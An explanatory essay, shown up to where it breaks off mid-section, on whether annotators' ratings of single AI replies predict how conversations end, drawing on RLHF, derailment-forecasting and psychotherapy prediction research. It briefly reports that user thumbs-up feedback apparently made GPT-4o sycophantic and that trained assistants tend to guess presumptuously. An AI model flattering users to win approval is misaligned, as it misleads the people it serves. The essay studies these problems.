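# Whether human ratings of a single reply predict how a conversation turns out

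## What annotators predict when they rate a single reply

Developers of AI assistants need to tell good replies from bad ones, but most requests have no answer key, so they rely on human annotators. An annotator scores one message from the assistant, or reads two and picks the better. Developers use these judgments to compare models and to train them through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which moves a model towards replies that people rate highly. The annotator is usually not the person in the conversation and seldom finds out how it ended. Researchers have measured, in different ways, how well a score from one moment predicts the rest of the conversation and whether the user ends up better off. Their studies cover online discussions, psychotherapy, persuasion and conversations with AI.

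In an invented but ordinary case, a student writes to an assistant late in the evening. She has failed the same statistics exam twice, has told her parents that she passed, and can't sleep. An annotator sees her message and has to pick the better of two replies. One is a soothing message that plenty of people fail exams, nothing needs solving tonight, and she should try to rest. The other is a question, phrased kindly enough, about what she thinks will happen when her parents find out.

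The soothing reply reads better because it is warm and suits the hour. But an annotator who picks it to help the student is also predicting that she will calm down, sleep, and face the problem more readily tomorrow, rather than come back for more comfort the next night. An annotator who picks the question is predicting that she will answer it, but she may feel accused and close the window, and then the question won't have helped her. The only question on the form is "which is better?", so each annotator's answer includes a prediction about the student's next few messages, even if they never put it into words.

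For *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers cut off real emotional-support conversations partway and had three language models each write the next reply, given everything said up to that point. Separate annotators then compared the replies in pairs. Three people judged each pair and the majority decided, which produced 2,800 labelled pairs. The models wrote these replies after the original conversations took place, so no support-seeker ever answered one.

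### From a click to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known method for training a model on human ratings. The paper introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rate outputs. For each prompt, a contractor scored four to nine outputs from 1 to 7 for overall quality, ticked boxes for particular faults, and then ranked the outputs from best to worst. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

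The researchers then trained a second model, the reward model, to reproduce the comparisons. It takes a prompt *x* and a reply *y* and returns a single number *r*(*x*, *y*). Training adjusts those numbers so that

P(annotator prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two replies differ by 1 in reward, the model in effect expects annotators to prefer the higher one about 73% of the time. In the last step the assistant writes a reply to a prompt, receives the reward model's number for it, and shifts towards replies that earn more. There the episode ends. The student's answer, or her silence, never enters the calculation. If a reply deserves credit for something that happens three messages later, the annotator must have put that credit into the ranking in advance.

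Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly, but they start from the same sort of preference data. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes scales that run from "A much better" to "B much better", thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons inside products, and the public site Arena, where visitors vote between two models' answers. In a long conversation, annotators normally judge only the reply to the final prompt. AI models now supply some of the judgments too, though Lambert says the proportion is unknown for the latest systems.

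The same kind of rating also serves as a benchmark. Ouyang and colleagues measured success mainly by how often annotators preferred the new model's output to a baseline's, and Arena compares models by its visitors' votes. A developer who takes such a score as a sign that users will fare better is relying on annotators' guesses in both training and evaluation.

### Quality, forecasts and who does the rating

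A quality rating scores whether a reply is accurate, clear, civil and on the subject. An annotator can mostly judge this by reading the reply and perhaps checking some facts. In a forecast rating, the annotator predicts, explicitly or implicitly, what will happen later because of the reply, such as that the student will sleep, tell her parents, or stop writing.

In practice the two are often mixed, as they were in the InstructGPT project. OpenAI at first had annotators mark outputs as "potentially harmful", which is a forecast rating. It dropped the label because, as Ouyang and colleagues explain, the label required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text. Yet the instructions for the final evaluations still define a harmless output as one that should not cause physical, psychological or social harm, and for some hard cases they direct annotators to ask which output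 is more likely to harm the end user, which also requires a forecast.

The value of some replies lies mostly in what they lead to. If a user asks about "football" without saying which sport, an assistant can guess or ask. The guess looks complete and the question looks like a delay, because the question's value appears only after the user answers it. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that assistants so often guess because annotators who see only the conversation so far tend to prefer complete but presumptuous answers. The essay *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* traces the overeagerness of trained models to the same cause. The hard question to the student has a similar problem, and it may also hurt.

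Annotators may not be rating the same thing. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Two annotators who expect the same things to happen next could therefore disagree about the student's replies only because they define the word differently.

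Whether an annotator can be wrong depends on the annotator's role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, and then the designers can overrule them at will. They may hold a kind of authority, as a representative sample of the public whose preference settles the matter. Or they may give evidence about some fact. A forecast is evidence, because whether the student tells her parents doesn't depend on the annotator's standing. An annotator who reports only "I would rather receive this reply" has made no claim that later events could refute, which becomes a problem when someone else treats that report as a prediction.

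Users can also rate their own conversations. In *Substance over Style* (Srinivas, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 31 people held 155 conversations with five AI health coaches and rated each one. Three professional coaches then read the transcripts and answered the same questions. Agreement between professionals and users, on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.25 for questions about motivational interviewing (a counselling style that draws out a client's own reasons for change) to 0.52 for usability. Other things equal, users were less satisfied with an AI coach that helped them explore the motivation behind their goals, although the human coaches interviewed for the study count understanding goals and motives among their core skills. The researchers suspect that much of this result comes from one agent that asked about users' motives and never seemed to stop asking.

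The user's rating is better evidence than the annotator's of how the conversation felt, but it does not show whether the conversation helped. The coaching sessions lasted an hour and a half, and the study did not follow anyone into the next month, so it cannot show whether a user who disliked all the questions later slept better. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a commercial example, in which the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal for an update to its GPT-4o model. The company believes that these clicks probably helped to make the model too eager to please, though the users who tried it before launch had seemed to like it.

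### The target of a forecast

To check a forecast, somebody has to say what it is a forecast of. Fix a history *h* and a candidate reply *a*. Choose an outcome *Y* that can be measured later, for instance whether the student has told her parents within a week (1 if yes, 0 if no). Then define

*Q*(*h*, *a*) = E[*Y* | history *h*, reply *a*, and the conversation then continues in a stated way].

This is the expected outcome, meaning the average of *Y* over many conversations that share the history, receive the reply and continue from there. It depends on which assistant continues the conversation. The same soothing reply has a different expected outcome if the assistant brings up the parents next morning than if it goes on soothing for as long as she writes. An annotator who doesn't know which assistant will write the later replies is predicting an outcome that is only partly specified.

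Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, use a quantity of this form, which they call the multiturn-aware reward. They have a language model simulate the user and continue the conversation from each candidate reply, then score the resulting conversations for task success, length and engagement, and average the scores. They do this because replies that are good individually may not work well together. For example, an assistant might write a good introduction to an article and then, on request, a good conclusion that doesn't fit it. Ordinary conversation records alone can't supply *Q*, because each one shows only what followed the reply the assistant sent.

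A rating is *valid for choosing between replies* if it puts them in the same order as *Q*, even if it uses a different scale. Suppose an annotator scores four replies to the student on a scale of 1 to 7, and we somehow know *Q* for each reply. The numbers are invented.

| Reply | Rating (1–7) | *Q*: chance that she tells her parents within a week |
|---|---|---|
| Soothes | 6 | 0.40 |
| Soothes briefly, then asks a gentle question | 5 | 0.60 |
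| Asks the hard question | 4 | 0.55 |
| Lists study tips | 3 | 0.30 |

Four replies make six pairs. The annotator correctly ranks the study tips below each of the other three replies and the gentle question above the hard one, which accounts for four pairs. In the other two, the annotator wrongly ranks the soothing reply above each question. Pairwise accuracy is therefore 4 out of 6, or 67%, compared with an average of 50% for random guessing.

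That figure hides something. Training and deployment both favour the reply at the top, and here the top-rated reply gives up 0.20 in *Q* against the best one. An annotator whose only mistake was to swap the two questions would score 5 out of 6 and lose just 0.05. Errors at the top cost the most, and pairwise accuracy counts them all alike. (Real gaps may be far smaller than these, since there is a limit to what one reply can change.)

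The reward model also doesn't recover the size of the gap. A difference in reward reflects how consistently annotators prefer one reply to another. If nearly all of them slightly prefer the soothing reply, the model gives it a much higher reward, even when *Q* is the same for both replies.

### Measuring a forecaster

Predictive validity is how well a rating made now agrees with an outcome measured later. Two measures of it are pairwise accuracy against *Q* and the correlation between scores and later outcomes. Any claim of predictive validity has to name the outcome, because a rating might predict quite well whether the student writes back tonight without predicting whether she tells her parents.

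The base rate is how common an outcome is among the conversations under study, and it can make a forecaster look much better or worse than the forecasts deserve. For example, if 100 of 1,000 conversations end badly, an annotator might flag 80 of those 100 as likely to end badly, along with 180 of the 900 that end well. The false positive rate, which is the share of good endings wrongly flagged, is then 20%. The annotator is right about 80% of the conversations, but predicting a good ending every time would be right 90% of the time. Only 80 of the 260 flagged conversations end badly, so more than two in three flags are wrong. If half the conversations ended badly and the annotator's error rates stayed the same, four in five flags would be correct.

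Ranking replies well is also a separate skill from giving accurate probabilities. Someone who put the chances for the four replies in the table, from top to bottom, at 90%, 97%, 95% and 85% would have the order exactly right and every number far too high. Someone else might put all four at 46%, which would be correct on average but wouldn't help in choosing between them. The order is enough to pick the better of two replies, but deciding whether a conversation is going badly enough to bring in a human requires an accurate probability.

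### Why agreement settles so little

Reliability is how much annotators agree with one another, or with their own earlier ratings. It is easy to measure because nobody has to wait for an outcome, and papers report it far more often than predictive validity. Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply as before in 68% of them.

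Low reliability limits how well a rating can predict an outcome. Someone who reverses a judgment within the week can't have been right both times. In classical test theory, the correlation between a rating and any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the rating's reliability, so a reliability of 0.49 caps the correlation at 0.70. Higher reliability raises this limit but doesn't guarantee that the rating predicts the outcome.

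Annotators may agree most on the qualities that are easiest to see. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts scored emotional-support replies for how far they soothed, reframed or endorsed. Their agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing. So experts can recognize a soothing reply, but their agreement does not show whether soothing helped anyone. Müller (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, found that outsiders' scores on many supposedly separate qualities reflected one overall impression, a halo effect. If annotators share that impression, they will agree on many qualities they have not really examined.

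Annotators can agree with one another more often than they agree with users. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution*, Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues (2026) took 100 conversations with a cooking and DIY assistant on Amazon's Alexa, each rated 1–5 by the user, and asked three annotators to rate the transcripts from the user's point of view. With ratings grouped into negative (1–2) and positive (3–5), the annotators agreed with one another 80% of the time and with the users 61% of the time. Marking every transcript positive would have matched the users 60% of the time, because the sample held twenty conversations at each of the five ratings. The annotators' scores did have some relation to the users', with a rank correlation of 0.24, compared with 0.70 among the annotators themselves. These annotators read the whole conversation and only had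 to judge what the user had thought of it. An annotator forecasting from a single reply sees less of the conversation and also has to predict how the rest will go.

Adding annotators helps only with the mistakes they make independently. If three people are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 78% of the time. If warm phrasing misleads all three in the same cases, their majority is still right only 70% of the time, and their perfect agreement will make the ratings look more reliable than they are.

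We therefore need evidence about outcomes to tell whether annotators can order replies as *Q* does, and people who have looked at such evidence disagree about what to do. Some think people can foresee outcomes because readers notice early signs of where a conversation is heading. Sceptics answer that even experts' forecasts are too weak to trust. Others would rather not ask for forecasts at all. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that annotators should give feedback only after they have seen the consequences, real or simulated. Still others would keep human forecasts as the training signal even if they are imperfect.

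## The case that people can foresee where a conversation is going

People forecast conversations whenever they take part in one. They change the subject when a friend is losing interest or try another argument when the first is getting nowhere, which would be pointless if they couldn't tell how the other person was likely to react. Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, start from this everyday ability to foresee where a discussion is likely to go and adapt to it. Most adults have also had decades of practice, usually with feedback within seconds. On this view, an annotator who compares two replies to the student with the failed exams is using a lifelong skill, and the forecast implicit in their score is useful.

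People can foresee where a conversation is going only if early messages contain signs of what will happen later and readers notice them. Much of the evidence comes from online arguments, which leave complete records and sometimes end in a personal attack, which is easy to identify.

### Signs in the first two messages

Wikipedia's volunteer editors discuss articles on public talk pages. In *Conversations Gone Awry*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018) reconstructed about 50 million of these discussions from the site's edit history. They looked for ones that began politely and ended with one of the first two participants attacking another participant. A toxicity classifier picked out candidates, three crowdworkers read each one, and the researchers kept only the 14% in which all three saw a personal attack in the last comment. Other crowdworkers checked that the earlier comments were civil.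 The researchers then matched each conversation with one from the same talk page that had stayed civil, as close in time as possible, so that nobody could predict the attacks just by knowing which topics attract fights. This left 1,270 conversations in matched pairs, averaging 4.6 comments each.

Volunteers read only the first comment and first reply from each of two conversations, then guessed which conversation had ended in an attack. Over 100 pairs, the majority answer of three volunteers was right 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. One pair came from the talk page about the Dyatlov Pass incident, a 1959 hiking disaster. In one conversation, an editor demands to know why the article leaves something out and gets a barbed question in reply. In the other, an editor asks whether a newspaper counts as a reliable source and says "I don't think" the article should rely on it alone.

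The researchers counted such cues. Conversations that later turned nasty were more likely to open with a direct question or a sentence beginning with "you". Those that stayed civil were more likely to open with thanks, a greeting, an offer to share the work, or a hedge such as "it seems". The first reply also contained signs, whether or not the future attacker wrote it. When the future attacker had opened the conversation, the other editor also tended to use "you" more in the reply, perhaps to push back at a first hint of aggression.

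A simple statistical model that used only politeness cues and the type of opening picked the right conversation in 61.6% of pairs, and adding toxicity scores raised this to 64.9%. The editors' experience on the site was almost no help (51.2%). In the 282 pairs where the attack came after the fourth comment, the model using politeness cues and type of opening was right 67.4% of the time, so it did more than detect quarrels that were about to break out.

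The human score of 72% is evidence of foresight, but it overstates how well an individual reader can predict. With 100 pairs, the margin of error runs from about 63% to 81%. The score also comes from a majority vote of three people, who would each need to be right only about 65% of the time to produce it if their errors were independent. Choosing between two conversations is also easier than judging one. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, someone who chooses correctly in 72% of pairs would classify about 66% of single conversations correctly.

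In *How Did We Get Here?*, Hua, Chernogor and colleagues (2024) made the task harder by removing the last three comments, as well as any attack, from 20 discussions on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Students who read these transcripts were right 60% of the time about whether an attack followed. Other students read a short human-written summary of the speakers' tone and tactics, and were right 62% of the time. They were more confident than the transcript readers, at 4.0 against 3.5 on a five-point scale, and finished in about a quarter of the time. Annotators who are more confident in their forecasts may therefore be hardly any more accurate.

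The same cues appear in programmers' discussions, though none is strong. In *Toxicity Ahead*, Imran, Zita and colleagues (2025) studied discussions on GitHub, where people share and discuss code. Question words such as "why" and "how" appeared in 57% of the comments where a discussion began to sour, but also in 44% of ordinary comments. In 34 of 198 toxic threads, the researchers found no earlier sign of trouble, even though they knew how each thread ended.

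Predicting an attack is much harder for a language model than recognizing one. In *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) trained the same small model on Wikipedia discussions in two ways. It identified attacks with 95.5% accuracy when the final comment was included and predicted them with 65.4% accuracy when that comment was removed. Forecast ratings are likewise harder than quality ratings, because raters have to judge a part of the conversation they can't see.

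### Knowing when to wait

People in real conversations can often wait and see, but a reader who has to guess after two messages can't. Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026), in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, built a game that lets players wait. Nine student volunteers read discussions from Change My View one comment at a time. After each comment, a player either revealed the next one or raised an alarm to predict a personal attack. The aim was to raise the alarm before an attack appeared, and to read calm discussions to the end without raising it. Half the discussions had ended in a comment that moderators removed for rudeness or hostility. After a warm-up, the players went through ten discussions in each of two rounds and learned after each discussion whether they had been right. Both rounds used the same 84 discussions, but no player saw the same discussion twice.

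In the first round, players raised false alarms in 24.4% of the calm discussions and caught 48.9% of the attacks in time. In the second, they raised false alarms in 15.6% and caught 55.6%, for an overall accuracy of about 70%. Tran and colleagues had benchmarked 13 forecasting models, and the most accurate was a version of Google's Gemma 2 that they had trained for the task. Given the same discussions as the players, this model raised false alarms in 36.2% of the calm ones but caught more attacks than the players did. Its overall accuracy was similar to theirs in the second round.

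These percentages come from only 45 readings of calm discussions per round. The players' false alarms fell from 11 to 7, which could easily be luck. The gap between the players' second round and the model is less likely to be luck, since 7 in 45 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 8% to 29%. But Gemma 2 dates from 2024 and the version in the game has only 9 billion parameters, so the result does not show that people outdo the strongest models of 2026.

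Kim and colleagues examined how the players avoided false alarms, using the model's own estimate of the chance of an attack as a measure of tension. The players raised alarms at a lower average tension than the model did (0.61 versus 0.72), so they were not waiting for more provocation. Their timing was different. Tension fell with the very next comment after only 24% of the players' alarms, compared with 61% of the model's. The researchers conclude that people hold back when they sense that a tense moment will pass.

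This reading is plausible, but the contrast between 61% and 24% probably overstates the evidence for it. The model raises an alarm when its own estimate is unusually high, and some of those peaks are errors that disappear at the next comment whatever the speakers do. The players' alarms did not depend on the model's estimate, so there is less reason to expect a fall after them. It is fairer to compare only the model's false alarms. Tension fell after 71.6% of them overall and after 78.6% of those where a player had chosen to wait, which is a much smaller difference in the same direction.

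The researchers then added waiting to the forecasting system. When the estimated chance of an attack passes the alarm threshold, a second language model writes ten possible next comments. The forecasting model adds each one separately to the conversation and estimates the chance of an attack again. If the estimate falls to the threshold or below for more than seven of the ten, the system waits for the real next comment instead of raising an alarm. In one thread about age-gap relationships, a commenter asked a pointed question about what the previous speaker was trying to say. The original model would have raised an alarm. Nine of the ten simulated replies were calm, so the new system waited, and the commenter later explained that the question had been sincere.

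On the full test set, waiting cut the false positive rate from 34.3% to 26.7% and left accuracy at 70.9%. The system also caught fewer attacks, with recall falling from 76.1% to 68.4%. Waiting at random moments cut the false positive rate only to 30.2% and slightly lowered accuracy. The researchers also tried raising the alarm threshold, and they chose the threshold by looking at the test answers, which gave this method an advantage. At the same false positive rate as the waiting rule, the higher threshold caught 66.8% of attacks, only 1.6 points fewer. On the Wikipedia discussions, the higher threshold did better than waiting. The researchers who built that collection had removed conversations with rude comments before the end, which left few recoveries to anticipate.

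The experiment gives some support to the idea that looking one step ahead improves a forecast, and it suggests that forecasts should be open to revision. Tran and colleagues measure this by counting how often a model withdraws its prediction of an attack by the end of the conversation, then subtracting the mistaken withdrawals. The Gemma model withdrew a prediction correctly in 8.4% of all conversations and mistakenly in 6.6%. An annotator who scores a single reply and then moves on cannot revise in this way.

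### Judging people from brief clips

Psychologists found signs of this ability long before anyone collected forum arguments. *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences* (Ambady and Rosenthal, 1992) combined 38 results from 44 studies in which people judged somebody from at most five minutes of behaviour, mostly on video or audio. Sixteen of the results concerned whether a person was lying. Others concerned whether strangers' impressions matched students' ratings of a teacher, supervisors' ratings of a therapist, a patient's depression, or a therapist's success in referring alcoholic patients for treatment.

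The average correlation between judgment and outcome was 0.39, with a likely range from 0.34 to 0.48, and all 38 results were positive. Ambady and Rosenthal equate a correlation of that size with classifying nearly 70% of cases correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. Judgments based on clips shorter than 30 seconds were about as accurate as those based on clips of four or five minutes. The average correlation was also no lower than in several older studies that had used long interviews, psychological tests or the opinions of colleagues. If people can predict this much from half a minute of behaviour, they might also be able to predict something from a single message.

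However, people who rate text have less to go on than most of these judges did. When judges saw the face and body, the average correlation was 0.54. In the six results where they had only a transcript, it was 0.29, though with so few results the difference could be chance. The studies also measured the accuracy of groups. They typically pooled the ratings of dozens of judges (the median was 37), which cancels many individual errors, while a pair of AI replies might have only three raters.

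Most of these judgments were also not forecasts. A person in a deception experiment is already lying when the judge watches the clip, and a depressed patient is already depressed. Murphy and Hall (2021), in *Capturing Behavior in Small Doses*, a review of later work with such clips, note that researchers use "predictive" loosely and that the outcome need not come after the behaviour. Often the outcome is itself an impression, such as a supervisor's opinion of a therapist, and a stranger may match it because the two have similar tastes. The studies show that people can read one another quickly, but they are much weaker evidence that people can foresee how an exchange will develop. Clinicians' forecasts about their own clients are a more direct test.

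### What happens when bad endings are rare

In the studies of online arguments, researchers chose the conversations so that half ended in an attack. Attacks are normally much rarer. *Conversations Gone Awry* cites an earlier estimate that about 1% of Wikipedia comments are antisocial. At that rate, at most about 1 in 20 discussions of four or five comments can contain an antisocial comment.

Suppose, then, that people with the second-round scores from the game read 1,000 conversations, of which 50 will end in an attack. They catch 55.6% of the 50, or about 28. They also raise false alarms in 15.6% of the other 950, or about 148. That makes 176 alarms, of which only 16% are right. In general, with recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*,

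share of alarms that are right = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The table applies the same recall and false positive rate to three base rates.

| Conversations ending in an attack | Correct alarms per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 278 | 78 | 78% |
| 1 in 20 | 28 | 148 | 16% |
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 154 | 3.5% |

The software does worse than people. If 1 in 20 conversations led to an attack, about 10% of the original Gemma model's alarms would be right, or about 12% with the waiting rule. People would have to cut their false positive rate to about 3% for half their alarms to be right at that base rate, while still catching 55.6% of the attacks. They might raise fewer alarms if they knew that attacks were rare, but then they would probably miss more attacks.

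An alarm that is right 16% of the time triples the chance of finding an attack, so a moderator with time to watch only a few discussions would do better to watch the flagged ones. But it is a poor basis for interrupting people, since about five out of six alarms are false. Kim and colleagues cite a study of a tool that warns people about tension in their discussions, in which 62% of users reported false alarms as a common problem. A forecaster that predicts derailment too often adds to that problem. When Zhang, McKeown and Muresan tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on a set in which half the conversations derailed, it predicted derailment in 73.6% of them.

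The base-rate objection is weaker against preference ratings than against alarms, because a rater choosing the better of two replies only has to rank them correctly. But that choice requires a kind of knowledge that these experiments did not measure.

### Foreseeing an ending and choosing a reply

The volunteers in *Conversations Gone Awry* compared two conversations between different people, while an annotator compares two replies to the same person after the same history. Much of what helped the volunteers, such as an irritated opening or a stubborn tone, is part of that history and therefore the same for both replies, so the annotator has only the effect of each reply to judge. Someone could be good at predicting which conversations will fail without knowing which of two replies would save one.

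Even a cue that predicts failure may not cause it. On Wikipedia, direct questions were followed by attacks more often, but an editor who is already annoyed may both ask blunt questions and lose their temper later. If so, softening the question would hide the warning sign without reducing the annoyance. In line with this explanation, when someone other than the future attacker started the conversation, the opening comment looked much like that of a civil conversation, and the signs of trouble grew clearer once the attacker joined in. Zhang, Chang and colleagues note that their analysis is correlational and that finding causes would take randomized experiments. An annotator who marked down the blunt question to the student because blunt questions precede fights would be assuming that a correlation among Wikipedia editors shows how to talk to her.

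Wikipedia's moderators may not impose formal sanctions such as blocks before anyone has broken a rule, so when they see trouble coming they can intervene only informally. Some of the moderators in Schluger, Chang and colleagues (2022), *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions*, described interventions that brought a discussion back on topic before it broke down. Others noticed the danger in time, but this did not tell them what to write, and their interventions backfired.

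Later replies can also make a reasonable forecast wrong. *Conversations Gone Awry* reports that some of the conversations both its volunteers and its models misjudged had seemed headed for a fight but stayed civil because someone kept calm or made amends. The choice of reply could matter a great deal at a pivotal moment, where the expected outcome varies widely with what someone says next, but may matter very little elsewhere. An annotator might correctly foresee that the student will not tell her parents this week, but if that is true whichever reply she receives, the forecast gives no reason to prefer either one.

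## The case that expert forecasts of outcomes are weak

Researchers who checked psychotherapists' forecasts have often found them poor, even though therapists should forecast better than volunteers who read strangers' arguments online. Therapists have years of training, talk with the same client week after week, and can ask about anything that puzzles them. Sceptics about forecast ratings cite this record. If a therapist can't tell which clients will get worse, an annotator who has read one reply to a stranger seems unlikely to know which reply will help.

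Much of the research compares clinical judgment, meaning an expert's unaided forecast about a patient, with a statistical rule. The rule combines a few facts about the patient in a fixed way, usually with weights derived from earlier patients whose outcomes are known.

### Clinicians against formulas

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' forecasts with those made by formula. He distinguished the information a forecaster has from the way the forecaster combines it. A parole board and a formula can both use a prisoner's age, offences and conduct in prison, but the board discusses the case while the formula adds up points. Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies that compared the two methods, depending on how strict the selection was, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

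Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the evidence again in "Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment", a 1989 article in *Science*. In one of their examples, Lewis Goldberg had asked 29 psychologists and trainees to decide from personality test results whether psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic. The judges were right 62% of the time on average, and the best of them reached 67%. A simple formula that added three of the test's scores and subtracted two others was right 70% of the time. The task was diagnosis rather than forecasting, but the judges and the formula had the same test results, so the difference must come from how they combined them.

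In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies that compared clinicians' predictions about human health and behaviour with those made by formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. If that is a relative gain, 60 correct predictions in every 100 would become 66. In an earlier paper, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 such studies. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 64 and clinicians in 8, while the two did about equally well in the other 64. Other ways of analysing the studies lowered the share in which formulas were clearly more accurate from 47% to as little as 33%.

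Experts seldom beat a formula, but they often equal one, so this result is less lopsided than people often make it sound. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces a 1996 preface in which Meehl stressed that no more than 5% of the 136 studies favoured the clinician. The figure is nearly right, since 8 out of 136 is 6%, but a reader could easily and wrongly conclude that the formulas won all the rest. A later meta-analysis of 67 studies, all about mental health practitioners, again found the formulas somewhat more accurate overall, with an advantage of 13% in the most rigorous comparisons. Even a tie may be a reason to use the formula, which costs less than an expert's time.

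### Three names out of 550

The best-known test of therapists' forecasts took place at a university counselling centre. *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (Hannan, Lambert and colleagues, 2005) compared therapists' predictions of who would get worse with those of a rule based on a questionnaire. The figures here come from *Routine Outcome Monitoring* (Barkham, de Jong and colleagues, 2023). Forty therapists, half of them trainees, predicted which of their clients would end therapy worse off than they began it. The researchers told them to expect about 8%, or 44 of the 550 clients. The therapists named three clients. Forty got worse, including only one of those three.

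Anyone who drew three names from a hat would have got at least one right about one time in five, so even the single success could be luck. It came from a trainee. The psychologist Michael Lambert (2016), in *Top 10 Things Learned After Two Decades of Tracking Client Treatment Progress*, reports that the licensed therapists in the study did not identify a single client who deteriorated. (This is not the Lambert who wrote the textbook on RLHF.)

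Overall accuracy makes the therapists' predictions look better than they were. They were right about 509 of the 550 clients (92.5%), but predicting that nobody would get worse would have been right about 510 (92.7%) without identifying any client who needed help.

The rule uses a 45-item questionnaire about symptoms, relationships and daily life, which clients fill in before each session. Lambert described the method in *Presidential address* in 2007. Researchers sorted 11,492 earlier patients into 50 bands by starting score and calculated the usual course of recovery for each band. The rule compares a new client's score with the usual course for that client's band. The therapist receives a yellow warning if the score falls roughly among the worst 15% for that stage of therapy, and a red one if it falls among the worst 10%. By the study's definition, a client has deteriorated if the final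 score is at least 14 points worse than the first and still in the range typical of patients.

Published accounts differ on how many deteriorating clients the rule caught. According to the abstract by Hannan and colleagues, the rule had flagged 85% of these clients by their third session and 100% by the end of therapy. Barkham and colleagues report 36 of 40 clients, or 90%. However, de Wilde Brand, Clarke and Arntz (2022), in *The use of borderline personality disorder severity index-iv feedback*, say that the questionnaire results came from 492 clients, of whom 36 got worse. The 90% figure therefore probably divides the 36 clients from the questionnaire group by the 40 from the therapists' group.

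The 100% is less impressive than it sounds, because the rule uses the same questionnaire whose final score is used to judge whether a client has got worse. A client who finishes 14 points worse will nearly always have triggered a warning by then. The 85% is a real forecast, but a short-range one, because clients in this group attended only 4.44 sessions on average.

The rule also raises many false alarms. Lambert reports that the share of clients it flagged ranged from about 18% in some clinics to more than 40% in others. If it flagged 18% of the 550 clients (99 people) and caught 85% of the 40 who got worse (34 people), about a third of its warnings would be right. With 65 false alarms and 6 missed clients, its overall accuracy would be 87%, well below the accuracy of predicting that nobody gets worse. If it flagged 40% of clients and caught the same 34, only about 15% of its warnings would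 be right.

Even so, the rule would identify 34 clients for therapists to help, compared with one identified by their own forecasts. A false alarm does little harm, since the therapist can ask the client how things are going. Lambert says that in trials where therapists received progress reports on a random half of their clients, warnings cut deterioration among at-risk clients by a third to two-thirds, depending on the method.

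Hannan's comparison is less even than Goldberg's. The rule used answers the client gave before every session, while the therapists relied on their own impressions. A therapist who saw a client improve in a way the questionnaire doesn't measure would also have counted as wrong. The study shows that therapists' unaided forecasts of this score were nearly worthless, but not how much of the rule's advantage came from better information rather than better use of it.

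### Missing what has already happened

Therapists may fail to foresee a decline because they don't notice it when it begins. Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2010), in *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?*, read the notes therapists wrote after 70 sessions at another university counselling centre. Each session was among the client's first ten, and the client's score on the same questionnaire was at least 14 points worse than at the start of therapy. Therapists recorded that the client had got worse in only 15 of the notes, or 21%. They recorded an improvement in two and didn't mention progress in 41. In another six they gave the questionnaire score without comment, and counting those as noticed would raise the share to 30%.

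A therapist with a full caseload may find it hard to compare a client's state in the fifth session with the first, so the researchers repeated the exercise with 41 cases in which the score had worsened by at least 30 points from one session to the next, more than twice the threshold for a reliable change. Therapists had noted a decline in 32% of these cases.

Therapists might notice a decline and not write it down, so these percentages probably understate what they saw. But the same researchers also surveyed practising psychologists, and 32 of the 36 who gave usable answers said worsening symptoms were one way they could tell a client had deteriorated. If therapists do watch for worsening symptoms, a drop of 30 points should appear in more than a third of the notes.

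A decline partway through therapy doesn't determine how it will end, either. In *A mixed-method investigation of patient monitoring and enhanced feedback in routine practice*, Lucock, Halstead and colleagues (2015) used a ten-item questionnaire to follow 202 courses of treatment in Britain's National Health Service. By the fourth session, 26 patients had become clearly worse. This is how both groups, those 26 and the rest, had changed by their last session.

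| Change by session four | Ended reliably worse | No reliable change | Ended reliably better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse (26) | 9 (35%) | 12 (46%) | 5 (19%) |
| Little change (116) | 8 (7%) | 73 (63%) | 35 (30%) |
| Better (60) | 0 | 16 (27%) | 44 (73%) |

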